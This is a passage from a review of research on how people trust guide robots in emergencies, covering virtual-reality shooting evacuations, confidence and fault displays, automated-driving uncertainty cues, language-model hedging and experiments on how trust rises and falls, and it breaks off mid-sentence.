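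No published online evacuation study appears to include a robot that tells people not to follow it. Adding one speech bubble to the 2015 simulation would be enough to test this. Few people followed a silent robot after it took a detour, so a warning from that robot could hardly lower the figure much. By contrast, 71% followed the robot that took the direct route, so the researchers would do better to start with that one and have it announce a fault that nobody could have guessed from the walk.

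## Virtual-reality emergencies with a robot that admits confusion

Holbrook, Wagner and their colleagues built a virtual emergency in which a guide robot gets lost and acknowledges its confusion before a gunman attacks. The Turlock Journal reports that nearly three in five participants followed the robot into danger. The robot appears to have made the same admission to all participants, so this result cannot show whether the admission made people more or less willing to follow.

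### The tour and the admission

Participants first meet a physical robot in the laboratory. The robot explains that the study is collecting opinions on possible new campus buildings. They then put on a headset and see a copy of the room, with the robot in the same place. They sit on a swivelling chair and slide their feet to walk through the virtual space. The robot directs them to a lift, which takes them to two virtual buildings.

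In the first building, Holbrook and colleagues have participants practise the freedom that the robot reminds them they have. The robot follows them for two minutes while they explore, and at the end of the visit it asks them to lead the way out through any exit they like. Participants have therefore chosen an exit for themselves before the emergency, which nobody had done before the staged fire at Georgia Tech.

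The robot also claims that a separate program chooses the buildings and events at random. Without this claim, participants could reasonably suspect that the robot knew what was coming and which exit was safe. Participants learn during the consent procedure that life-threatening emergencies are possible, so the attack is not a complete surprise, but it comes after they have spent several minutes looking at classrooms and lounges.

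The robot makes its two obvious navigation errors in the second building. Holbrook and colleagues call this a period of "acknowledged confusion", but they do not quote the robot or explain how it acknowledges its confusion. An earlier description of the experiment, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, mentions the errors and "some confused wandering" but does not mention the robot admitting confusion.

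Without the robot's wording, nobody can tell whether it admitted only a past mistake or a continuing fault. An apology might even have helped the robot, as apologies did in the online experiments, but the ones that worked there came during the emergency.

Whatever the robot said, it then found the right room, so participants also saw it recover. Two errors on a tour should not destroy a person's confidence in the robot. Suppose someone starts out as confident as if they had seen it give nine right directions and one wrong one. If the tour adds eight right and two wrong, the total is 17 right out of 20, and their estimate of the robot's accuracy falls only from 90% to 85%.

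People may not keep count this way. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study of a simulated robot, participants judged the robot's reliability before they had enough evidence. Someone who made up their mind during the first tour, which has no planned errors, might treat the later confusion as an exception.

### What the robot does in the emergency

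Participants rate the robot on a tablet a few seconds before the shooting starts. In the first of three conditions, a humanoid robot gives directions, and in the second, a less humanlike robot does. Both robots first recommend hiding and later try to lead the participant to a distant exit near the gunman, although other people have been escaping through closer exits. In the third condition, the robot announces that it will power down and then does so.

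In the 2022 description, the robot makes one more error after leaving the hiding place. It stops at the end of a corridor and turns back towards the gunman's last position. Anyone still following can see this mistake, but the description doesn't say whether the robot comments on it. The system records how long each person follows, so the team could check whether people leave at that moment. This would test the effect of an error during an emergency better than the Georgia Tech results, which come from only a handful of people.

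The 2022 description also includes a fire scenario, in which the robot leads people through smoke and away from clearly marked exits. This scenario would be closer to a guide robot's intended job, but the 2023 methods paper covers only the shooting.

### Partial results

Neither of those papers reports how many people followed the robot. Some findings appear in UC Merced's *How I AI*, an interview with Holbrook. In one study, over half of the participants delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay. People were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, but the size of the difference is unclear because the interview doesn't include sample sizes or percentages for each type of robot.

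Staying in the room is weaker evidence of overtrust than walking towards the gunman, because a sensible person might stay without any advice. In the 2023 design, a shattered window suggests that the gunman is in or near the corridor, and a whiteboard in the room makes a good hiding place. The shutdown condition was partly meant to measure how many people would stay without advice, but UC Merced does not report its result.

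Following the robot towards the distant exit is harder to defend, because participants have seen other people escape through nearer doors. If those doors offer a 95% chance of escape, leaving the robot is the better choice even for someone who still thinks it is right 85% of the time. Participants might still suppose that the robot knows more than they do about the gunman's position, and the published design does not rule this out. But because they saw others escape, overtrust is a more convincing explanation here than at Georgia Tech, where smoke gave people a reason to avoid the familiar way out.

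If people are more willing to follow a humanoid robot, its warning about itself must overcome a stronger tendency to follow it. But they may also be more willing to obey when it tells them to leave. Holbrook recommends making robots less humanlike in some high-stakes settings, which would weaken the tendency to follow them without requiring the robots to detect their own faults.

### Did people see the exits?

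The Georgia Tech researchers had to ask people afterwards whether they had noticed the exit sign, but the virtual-reality system can record where people look, how far they stay from the robot and how much they turn their heads. It can also measure changes in pupil size and grip strength, which may indicate stress. Holbrook and colleagues planned to study whether stress stops people noticing exits, and whether the time people spend looking at an exit sign or at the robot predicts whether they follow the robot.

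Neither paper contains results from these measurements. In the interview, Holbrook describes robots "leading people past clearly marked exits", but people can walk past a sign without seeing it.

The distinction would affect what a faulty robot should tell people. People who never saw the exit need to know where it is, so "Use the door on your left" might be enough. Those who saw it but kept following the robot would need a reason to doubt the robot. Gaze data could show which group is larger, although glancing at a sign doesn't prove that a frightened person took it in.

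### Shutting down as a comparison

Nobody can follow a robot that has shut down, so researchers have to compare outcomes other than whether people follow the robot, such as how many escape through a nearby exit and how long they take. If people who keep getting directions do worse than people whose robot shut down, the guidance has harmed them.

The shutdown condition also gives a baseline for judging fault announcements. Suppose 80% of people escape quickly after the robot shuts down and 60% do when it keeps giving bad directions. A warning that raises the 60% to 70% helps, but switching the robot off would help more. A warning is worth adding only if it gets people out at least as well as a shutdown, or if it lets the robot keep giving directions that might still be right.

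That standard applies only when the robot's advice is bad, as it always is in this experiment. Measuring the harm from a needless shutdown would require two more groups in the same building, one with a robot that leads people to a safe exit and one with a robot that shuts down.

The shutdown message does not mention a fault, so participants who have just seen the robot get lost might think either that it has broken down or that such robots are meant to switch off in emergencies.

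### Isolating the admission

Nearly three in five people followed the robot, but this result doesn't show whether admitting its errors made them less or more likely to follow. If 80% would have followed a robot that made the same errors in silence, the admission stopped about a quarter of those people from following. If only 40% would have followed the silent robot, the admission made people more likely to follow.

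Admitting confusion could plausibly backfire by making people trust the robot more. In *Peek into the `White-Box'*, the street study mentioned earlier, only one participant reported trusting the robot less after it showed uncertainty. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research on a robot that made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike expressions and speech. People considered it more trustworthy than a neutral version that made no error, apparently because the reaction suggested that it understood what had happened. However, the two versions differed in both the error and the reaction, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

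The team's own 2024 experiments have a similar gap. In the first, a robot advised 135 people on whether images in a simulated drone mission showed enemies or civilians. It told everyone that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs. Its advice was random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their choice 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The disclaimer did not prevent harmful reliance on the robot, but without a comparison group that never heard it, the experiment cannot show whether it reduced that reliance.

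For the evacuation, the basic comparison needs only one new group. These people would watch the same two errors, but the robot would correct its course without mentioning them. It could make a neutral remark about the building instead, so that both robots spoke for equally long. From the tablet onwards, everything would be identical. Further groups could answer other questions:

| Group | During the tour | When the shooting starts |
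|---|---|---|
| Existing design | Two errors, which the robot admits | The robot asks people to follow |
| Silent errors | The same errors, with no admission | The same |
| Admission alone | No errors, but the robot mentions that it can get lost | The same |
| Current warning | Two errors, which the robot admits | The robot warns that it is still lost and tells people to use a near exit, but keeps indicating its route |
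| Shutdown | Two errors, which the robot admits | The robot powers down |

The first two groups would isolate the effect of the admission. Comparing the existing design with the current warning would test Robinette's proposal much more directly, because the two would differ only while people were choosing where to go. The "admission alone" group would show whether people respond to the robot's words when they have not seen it fail, as would usually be the case for office workers.

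The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 60% of people followed the robot after silent errors and 40% after an admission, researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 in each. In the present design, people already rate the robot's intelligence after both tours, so the same experiment could show whether an admission makes the robot seem more or less competent.

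### Related virtual-reality experiments

*A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* used a simulated knife attack to test whether people flee a virtual attacker as they would a physical one. An actor burst in on 80 people in a sports hall, and 55 others met a virtual attacker in a copy of the hall. Participants in both versions expected to lose £35 of their £40 payment if the attacker touched them. The two groups reported almost identical emotions and moved in similar ways, with some differences related to gender. This supports using virtual reality to study flight from an attacker, but none of the participants had a robot to follow.

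The virtual-reality sessions took about 90 minutes each, with one participant at a time. At that rate, a 200-person study comparing a robot that admits confusion with one that stays silent would take about 300 hours.

People in virtual reality do not always follow a robot's advice. In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), 75 participants searched a virtual maze with a drone that advised them which way to go. So few took its advice that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis. The task was a military search rather than an evacuation, but the result suggests that the high following rates at Merced depend on the robot or the situation.

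*The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024) is the closest virtual-reality test of a robot explaining its own error. Its 54 participants carried out two military house searches on a treadmill that let them walk in any direction. The robot made an error of ability, and the researchers compared trust with and without an explanation afterwards. They measured self-reported trust before the error, after it and at the end, and found no significant effect of the explanation or of a more humanlike manner. The experiment includes the comparison that the Merced design lacks, but the explanation was meant to repair trust, and the researchers measured trust rather than whether participants followed the robot. With 54 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

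No virtual-reality emergency study from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a robot or voice guide that expresses doubt. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI* describes a game in which a robot gives people subtle hints, rather than expressions of doubt, as they decide which casualties to treat first.

The closest evacuation study used human guides. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*, Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,048 exit choices by 131 people during fires in a virtual underground station. Instructions from fire wardens affected which exit people chose, and the size of the effect depended on whether the wardens seemed to be station staff or firefighters. Other evacuees also influenced the choices.

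The same method would suit studies of guide robots. Each person made about eight choices, so researchers could vary the warning, the robot's appearance and the crowd's behaviour without recruiting a new group for every combination. Repeated fires would surprise people less than the Merced design did, and people would soon learn whether the warnings were reliable. The results would therefore apply better to staff who have drilled with a robot than to visitors meeting one for the first time.

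According to Penn State's *CAREER*, a grant description, Wagner has US National Science Foundation funding until May 2027 to study whether a robot's commands and explanations can improve trust calibration during an evacuation. The project also aims to have the robot detect when somebody trusts it too much, which would let it warn the people still following it.

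## Confidence displays and fault reports tested outside emergencies

Few evacuation studies have tested robots that signal malfunction or uncertainty, so most evidence on how people respond to these signals comes from calmer settings. Researchers have tested confidence displays and fault reports with people who supervise robots, search buildings with them, solve puzzles with them or ride in automated cars. In one of the clearest experiments, a robot's statements of confidence seem to have led people to reject more of its wrong advice and accept more of its right advice. However, those people had practice and quick feedback, and they could always choose a safe alternative.

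### How supervising a robot differs from following one

People who supervise a robot usually make many choices with the same machine and see how each one turns out, so they can learn how much to rely on a low-confidence signal. They can also act on the signal by taking control of the robot or car. But evacuees who stop following a guide robot have to find their own way out, perhaps in a building they don't know.

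How much people rely on a machine may depend on how confident they are in their own abilities. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a study in which only the gap between people's trust in automation and their confidence in themselves predicted whether they relied on it. Later work with a more highly automated system did not find the same pattern. If the pattern does hold in evacuations, a robot's warning should make office workers, who know where the stairs are, more likely than visitors to stop relying on it.

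A useful signal lowers reliance on the robot only when the robot is wrong. A signal that lowers reliance equally whether the robot is right or wrong only makes the robot less useful. To distinguish the two, researchers have to record whether the robot was right at each choice, but many report only overall trust or use.

### Operators who can take the controls

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), from the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University, began with reports of past errors. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, they had people take a real robot through a slalom course. Operators could share the driving with the robot or let it drive itself, but its autonomous mode became less reliable at set points. These drops affected operators' trust and how often they changed mode, but trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's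 performance.

After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalties for them. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues recorded 400 mode changes in the runs where reliability varied, and only 39 followed a warning. This suggests that operators mostly changed mode for other reasons, perhaps because of what they could see the robot doing. The figure leaves out warnings that led to no change, so it doesn't show how often operators ignored warnings.

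Among people who changed mode after a warning, those who had received more warnings trusted the robot less and reacted more slowly to the latest warning, but spent more of the run in autonomous mode. These correlations were moderate, between 0.40 and 0.48 in magnitude. Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people who faced repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for autonomous mode because it was easier. Following the robot is also easier for an evacuee, so a fault report could lower trust without changing anyone's route.

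The team then displayed the robot's confidence during the run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) found in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that the display changed how operators divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a slide deck by Yanco, one of the researchers, 12 people drove without a display and 16 with one. Of those 16, half saw what the team called a semantic indicator and half saw a non-semantic one.

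According to the slides, operators with a display allocated control better, which presumably means they relied on the robot less when it was unreliable and more when it was working. They also changed mode more often and had a higher workload. The comparison is shaky because the average age was 37 in the group without a display and 22 in the group with one, so age could account for some of the difference.

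Yanco concludes that a robot should give feedback only when it is failing. A guide robot would then announce faults instead of constantly displaying its confidence. Evacuees would have less to watch, but they would also take silence as a good sign, which is dangerous if the robot misses many of its faults. Unlike the slides, a project summary on the grants database Grantome says that feedback can improve trust, but it also mentions the extra workload.

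The 2013 experiment also found that people lost trust when the robot became unreliable early in a run, but that a questionnaire at the end masked the loss. A companion paper, *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013), describes measures for comparing trust with performance while people are using the robot. Ideally, trust should rise and fall with performance.

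Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested a simpler signal, a single statement of the robot's confidence before each journey. The 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden map. Craters ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could drive it by hand, for a small deduction from their bonus, or abandon the task. The robot assessed its chances by simulating the journey 100 times and comparing the good results with the bad ones. It then reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

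Participants failed less often and abandoned more tasks when the robot gave this report than when it gave none. Self-reported trust rose slightly but not significantly, so the report seems to have prevented failures without reducing trust. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, which describes an online study of a similar task, also concludes that self-assessments helped people see when they could rely on the robot and choose how much autonomy to give it.

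These results suggest a selective effect but don't establish it. Some participants in the 2022 experiment received random reports and would have made an ideal comparison group, but Conlon and colleagues left them out of the test that showed fewer failures. People may have taken more care simply because the robot mentioned its chances of success. Participants also lost three bonus points for abandoning a task and five for failing it, so quitting made sense when the robot reported poor chances, but evacuees can't abandon an evacuation.

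### A robot that says how sure it is

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) studied how people decide whether to believe a robot's report about danger, a choice closer to an evacuee's. Online participants searched a simulated town building by building. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation and had to search the whole town again.

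The analysis covered 74 participants whose robot was always right and 68 whose robot had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or listed what their sensors had detected. The table shows the results for the robot with the faulty camera.

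| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot's advice | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Made the correct decision | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Completed the mission | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Followed right advice (estimate) | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Followed wrong advice (estimate) | 57% | 28% | 34% |

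The last two rows are estimates from the published averages. The faulty robot's advice was wrong about one time in six. If people followed a share *a* of the right advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, the overall share they followed is 5*a*/6 + *b*/6. The share of correct decisions is 5*a*/6 + (1 − *b*)/6, because rejecting wrong advice was correct. Solving these two equations for each group gives the estimates. They are rough because people who died had to search some buildings again, which may have changed the mix of right and wrong advice.

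If the estimates are about right, stating a confidence level halved the share of wrong advice that people followed and increased the share of right advice they followed. The overall following rate rose by about ten points, which was not statistically significant, so anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the confidence level had no effect. An evacuation study that counts followers without varying whether the robot is right could lead to the same mistake.

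The robot's calculated confidence fell when readings from its working microphone and chemical sensor conflicted with those from its broken camera, so it did not need to detect the camera fault itself. A guide robot's confidence might similarly fall when its camera shows a wall where its map has a door. If the robot had only the outdated map, its confidence would not fall, because nothing would contradict the map.

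With the robot that was always right, 87.8% of decisions matched its advice when it stated its confidence, compared with 93.4% when it gave only a verdict. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is plausible that stating confidence makes people less likely to follow correct advice, because hearing that the robot is 70% sure gives some of them a reason to reject it.

People trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one when both stated their confidence levels (6.15 compared with 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot earned this trust because stating its confidence made it more useful, so the similar scores may not show a failure of trust calibration. They are more worried that people who saw only a percentage also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although they could not have learned from the percentage that the camera was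 at fault. Evacuees need to know whether the same fault affects the robot's advice about other exits.

Participants also had advantages that evacuees lack. They learned whether the robot was right as soon as they entered a building, and over three missions they could work out a rule such as "ignore it below 75%". They could also wear protective gear, which added half a minute but kept them alive whatever the robot had missed. Evacuees who distrust a robot may have no equally safe alternative, because the other exit may be blocked too.

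### Robots that explain a fault

When a robot reports a fault and then carries on, people may trust it more than if it hadn't mentioned the fault. In *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (Correia, Guerra and colleagues, 2018), people took turns with a small humanoid robot to solve picture puzzles on a touchscreen. During the third puzzle, the robot stuttered mid-sentence, then froze for 50 seconds. Afterwards it either said nothing about the fault or explained, "There was a failure in my speech module". The puzzle resumed for some people and restarted for others.

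| | Trust when the puzzle continued | Trust when the puzzle restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot explained the fault | 88.9 | 81.4 |
| Robot said nothing | 82.6 | 84.8 |

A robot that never failed received a trust score of 90.9. When the robot failed but the puzzle continued, explaining the failure raised trust significantly, to near that level. When the puzzle restarted and people lost their progress, the explanation made no significant difference, and trust was slightly lower with it than without. Correia and colleagues suggest that an explanation alone may be too weak for a more serious failure. Even the restart was fairly trivial, since participants rated its impact at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5.

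The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether people would have rejected the robot's wrong moves. The fault was also in the robot's speech, which had little to do with its ability to place puzzle pieces. A guide robot's report that its map is wrong would be more serious. The researchers excluded one participant who left the room for help as soon as the robot froze and never heard what it said next. In a fire, the first people to leave a frozen robot would also miss its explanation, though they would need it less than those who stayed.

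When people know which part of a robot is faulty, they may still trust the other parts. Lewis and colleagues describe research in which distrust spread from a faulty function to others that the same subsystem controlled, but not to independent ones. If evacuees reason this way, a robot that names its fault could help them believe the rest of its warning. For example, if the robot says "My map is wrong," they have a reason to doubt its route, but not its statement that there is an exit sign behind them.

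Lewis and colleagues also cite findings that faults known in advance do not necessarily reduce trust, possibly because predictable failures are less risky. A building manager's warning that the robot sometimes gets lost may therefore not be enough to make staff cautious.

Telling people in advance how a robot is supposed to work can increase their reliance on it. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), 60 people played the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a large picture map beside them. They also had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares. Half of them were told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares.

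In the first two of three rounds, people with this explanation could concentrate more on the game, even around the time of the robot's errors. By the third round, the explanation made no difference because everyone had seen enough of the robot. Participants took no longer to report errors when they concentrated more on the game, so the extra reliance did little harm. The changes did not show up in the questionnaire answers. Most people would meet a guide robot in an emergency only once, so an explanation would still have its full effect.

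In newer work, the robot expresses regret as well as giving information. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that delivered bricks in one task and counted them in another, both modelled on building sites. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

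Most of the recovery came from items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly. People apparently liked how the robot dealt with the failure without fully believing that it would do better. These percentages describe changes within the same people over time, so they don't separate the effect of the apology from other reasons for trust to recover. The display was meant to repair trust, and there is no reason to think it discouraged anyone from relying on the robot when it was about to fail again. A sad face on a guide robot could therefore make people like the robot without warning them of another failure.

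### Uncertainty displays in automated cars

Automated driving resembles an evacuation more closely, because a driver may have only seconds to react and a mistake could be fatal. Researchers can measure how quickly people take over in a simulator, though nobody there is in real danger. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues published *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, a study of 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. One group had a display that continuously showed how able the car was to drive itself, and the other had none.

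Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, but also spent more time looking away from the road. Although they reported less trust in the car, they let it drive by itself more when it was performing well. Looking away would be dangerous if the display failed to show a fault, because drivers would be less likely to notice the fault themselves.

Johannes Beller, Matthias Heesen and Mark Vollrath reported a similar benefit that year in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen an uncertainty symbol had a longer time to collision than drivers who hadn't. But they also trusted the automation more, whereas Helldin's drivers trusted it less. The displays and scenarios differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They show that safer behaviour can accompany either higher or lower trust, so a team that judged its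 display by a trust questionnaire could reject one that improves safety.

The driving studies support showing uncertainty to people who already know what to do when it rises, but they are weaker evidence for showing it to evacuees who don't. A driver who takes over a working car has a steering wheel, a view of the road and years of practice, while an evacuee who stops following a robot has, at best, a visible exit sign or a remembered door. Drivers also sit in front of the display, whereas people following a robot through a crowd may lose sight of it.

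*Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios (2022)*, a dissertation from Georgia Tech, used simulated driving to study when people take a robot's advice under time pressure. A computer model of trust could predict their decisions, but less accurately when the robot made mistakes. The dissertation offers strategies for repairing broken trust, which would be harmful if the robot were still giving bad advice.

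### Robots among the public

In public places, people have no training and may not look at a robot. The street robot in *Peek into the `White-Box'* asked passers-by for help when it was unsure, but at first it had trouble getting their attention. When it met an obstacle it could not interpret, it flipped open a pair of lenses. People who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the obstacle highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help.

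Over the first few days, most people walked past. The researchers added a moving flagpole, which did little to increase engagement, and then tried a two-note beep. They deliberately made the signal unobtrusive because passers-by have no duty to help a delivery robot, whereas a fault announcement needs to be as intrusive as possible. The study recorded whether people engaged with the robot and what they thought of it, but not whether they relied on its judgment, so it can't show whether a sign of uncertainty lowers reliance selectively. People who looked through the lenses were also probably more curious about robots than those who walked past.

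A guide robot may show signs of trouble without any display, by hesitating or turning the wrong way. For *On Being Guided* (2026), Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues filmed ten gallery tours to study how visitors follow a robot between exhibits. The robot asked people to follow it but gave few other clues about what it would do next. Visitors watched its movements, guessed where it was going and corrected themselves when they were wrong. One visitor stepped forward while the robot was still turning, then had to stop and line up behind it again.

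Visitors also made allowances for the robot's mistakes. When two people were standing where it was trying to stop, it shuffled backwards and forwards until the visitor on the tour pointed to the robot and the two people moved. It then began its presentation facing the wall. On other tours, followers warned bystanders that the robot was coming or apologised for it. At the first exhibit, one couple waited behind the robot for a while before they realised it had arrived.

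The study did not test a fault signal, and people in the gallery had no strong reason to abandon the robot, though some left the tour early. But the study shows how people might interpret a guide robot's hesitation in a fire. They could think a pause means they have arrived, or that a wrong turn is part of a route they don't yet understand. Followers who are used to finding their own explanations for the robot's unclear behavior may do the same when the cause is a fault. Designers should therefore not rely on people to notice that a lost robot is moving strangely.

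### Doubt expressed by language models

Language models make it easy for a robot to express its uncertainty in ordinary words, but the best evidence on how people respond comes from written answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the answers began with a first-person phrase such as the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

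The higher accuracy suggests that people became more selective about which answers they relied on. An exploratory analysis attributed it to less reliance on wrong answers, though some of that reliance remained. If the same holds for a guide robot, "I'm not sure that this exit is clear" should reduce reliance on wrong directions more than "This exit may not be clear". However, the people answering medical questions had time to stop and think, which people evacuating a building may not have.

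No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when a robot that runs on a language model says aloud that it is unsure of its guidance. *See Something, Say Something* (Oza, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a patrol robot that uses language models to warn people about hazards. For example, it treats a knife in a kitchen as routine but raises an urgent alarm about a knife in a corridor. Its warnings are about the surroundings, not its own reliability.

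The robot took about 12 seconds on average to produce a message, mostly because it had to wait for models running on remote computers. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover about 14 metres in that time, enough to pass a side exit. A faster model took about five seconds but was worse at interpreting ambiguous scenes, such as those where a gun might be a toy. Newer models may be quicker. If a response takes more than 20 seconds, the robot uses a prewritten alert. It would be safer for a guide robot to start with the prewritten alert, which needs no network connection and whose wording can be tested beforehand.

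A fluent robot could also express doubt badly. The models that monitored their own progress in the simulated household tasks described earlier were usually too confident, and friendlier wording would not correct an inflated estimate. But if a model hedges every sentence, people will have no way to tell which hedges reflect real uncertainty.

### What should carry over to an evacuation

In an evacuation, staff who have drilled with the robot will probably be best able to use its confidence level to decide when to follow it. They can learn how often it is right when it reports 60% confidence, as Wang's participants could, and they know another way out. Visitors would see the number for the first time during the alarm, so it would be better for the robot to tell them to use another exit when its confidence falls below a fixed level.

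The extra workload that Yanco reports would probably be greater for evacuees, who also have to deal with smoke, noise and other people. A permanent display would compete with these for their attention. One abrupt change, such as the robot stopping, lowering its arms and giving a short order, would require less attention.

Reassurance is also likely to work in emergencies, because it doesn't depend on practice. In the puzzle experiment, people trusted a robot more when it named a fault and carried on, and in the simulated office fire they followed one that apologised for getting lost. People would probably keep following a guide robot that said "I had a fault, let's continue" even if it still had the fault, so it should say this only after rechecking its route.

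The percentages should not carry over to evacuations. In Wang's experiment, participants could protect themselves completely against the robot's mistakes in half a minute, and the drivers could take back control of a working car. A signal can't give evacuees an equally safe option if the building has none, so warnings will probably change fewer choices in a fire than they did in these tasks.

Researchers could test how much of the benefit comes from practice. One group of office workers would go through several drills with a guide robot that states its confidence and is sometimes wrong, and would learn after each drill whether it had been right. A second group would do the same drills with a robot that states no confidence. Weeks later, both groups and a third that had never encountered the robot would face an unannounced alarm with a robot that says it is 40% sure of its route. The robot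 would be right in half of the alarms, to show whether people stopped following it only when it was wrong.

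## Experiments on whether trust is harder to lower than to build

The evidence is mixed on whether trust in a robot is harder to lower than to build, as the staged fire at Georgia Tech might suggest. If it is, a faulty guide robot's warnings would start at a disadvantage. The idea combines three claims. Most of the evidence contradicts the first, that good experience raises trust faster than bad experience lowers it. There is little direct evidence on the second, that a warning lowers trust less than an equally strong reassurance raises it. There is some support for the third, that people go on following a robot after they have stopped trusting it.

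### Three good weeks and a bad one

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day they could choose a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, or a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it hadn't. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

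| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust fell faster than it rose, gaining 2.8 points over three good weeks and losing 4.4 in the bad week. This doesn't show how one failure compares with one success, because the robot failed three times in a row and 64 of the 110 cats died.

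The number of checks hardly rose in the fourth week, but this is weak evidence that people carried on as before despite trusting the robot less. The count includes the days before the first failure, and people who took the jungle trip saw no feeding results, so many could not have known that anything was wrong. There was no fifth week to show whether they would have checked more often.

Ullrich and colleagues use "overtrust" broadly, for any use of a machine beyond what it can do. By the narrower definition used here, many participants may have been unlucky. The average participant checked about eight times in the first three weeks and found the cat fed every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, would put the chance of a failure the next day at 10%. One missed meal would not kill the cat. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge the objection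 that anyone would trust a machine with such a good record.

The study also tested something close to an advance warning. Before the safari, half the participants watched the robot prepare the food badly, while the others watched it succeed. Starting trust was 3.5 after the bad demonstration and 6.5 after the good one. A week later, the scores were 6.8 and 7.6. Bad customer reviews had a smaller effect, which had disappeared by then. Neither the demonstration nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked or how many cats died.

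This suggests that a few successful drills with a guide robot could largely cancel the effect of a warning about it from the building's manager. Visitors who have never seen the robot work would have no such experience to offset the warning.

### One failure against one success

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the effect of single successes and failures on trust. Seventy-five people tried to pick out pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw a computer's suggestion and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

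A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. In trials that otherwise went the same way, a wrong suggestion lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct one raised it. Yang and colleagues cite two older experiments with the same pattern. In one, from 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, and their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

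Trust can still grow because failures are usually rare. If nine suggestions in ten are right, gains of about 1.5 points each add up to 13 or 14, and the one failure takes away about four. If only seven in ten are right, the losses slightly exceed the gains. By the end, trust averaged 82 for the computer that was right 90% of the time and 57 for the one that was right 70% of the time.

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, also found in a computer model that each failure lowered trust more than each success raised it, yet total gains exceeded total losses in every scenario. The least reliable robot, which completed a third of its tasks, ended up with the highest trust. These results follow from the model's rules, which include continuing trust repair, so they show what could happen rather than how people behave.

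In Yang's experiment, wrong suggestions lowered trust less when the person's final answer was still right. An evacuee might similarly forgive a robot that took a wrong turn during a tour but still found the meeting room. A newer experiment, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supports this. In it, 326 people bet $2 either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in a bin or on a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the person's stated confidence to get a score between −5 and 5, then measured how the score changed after the person watched a video of the robot.

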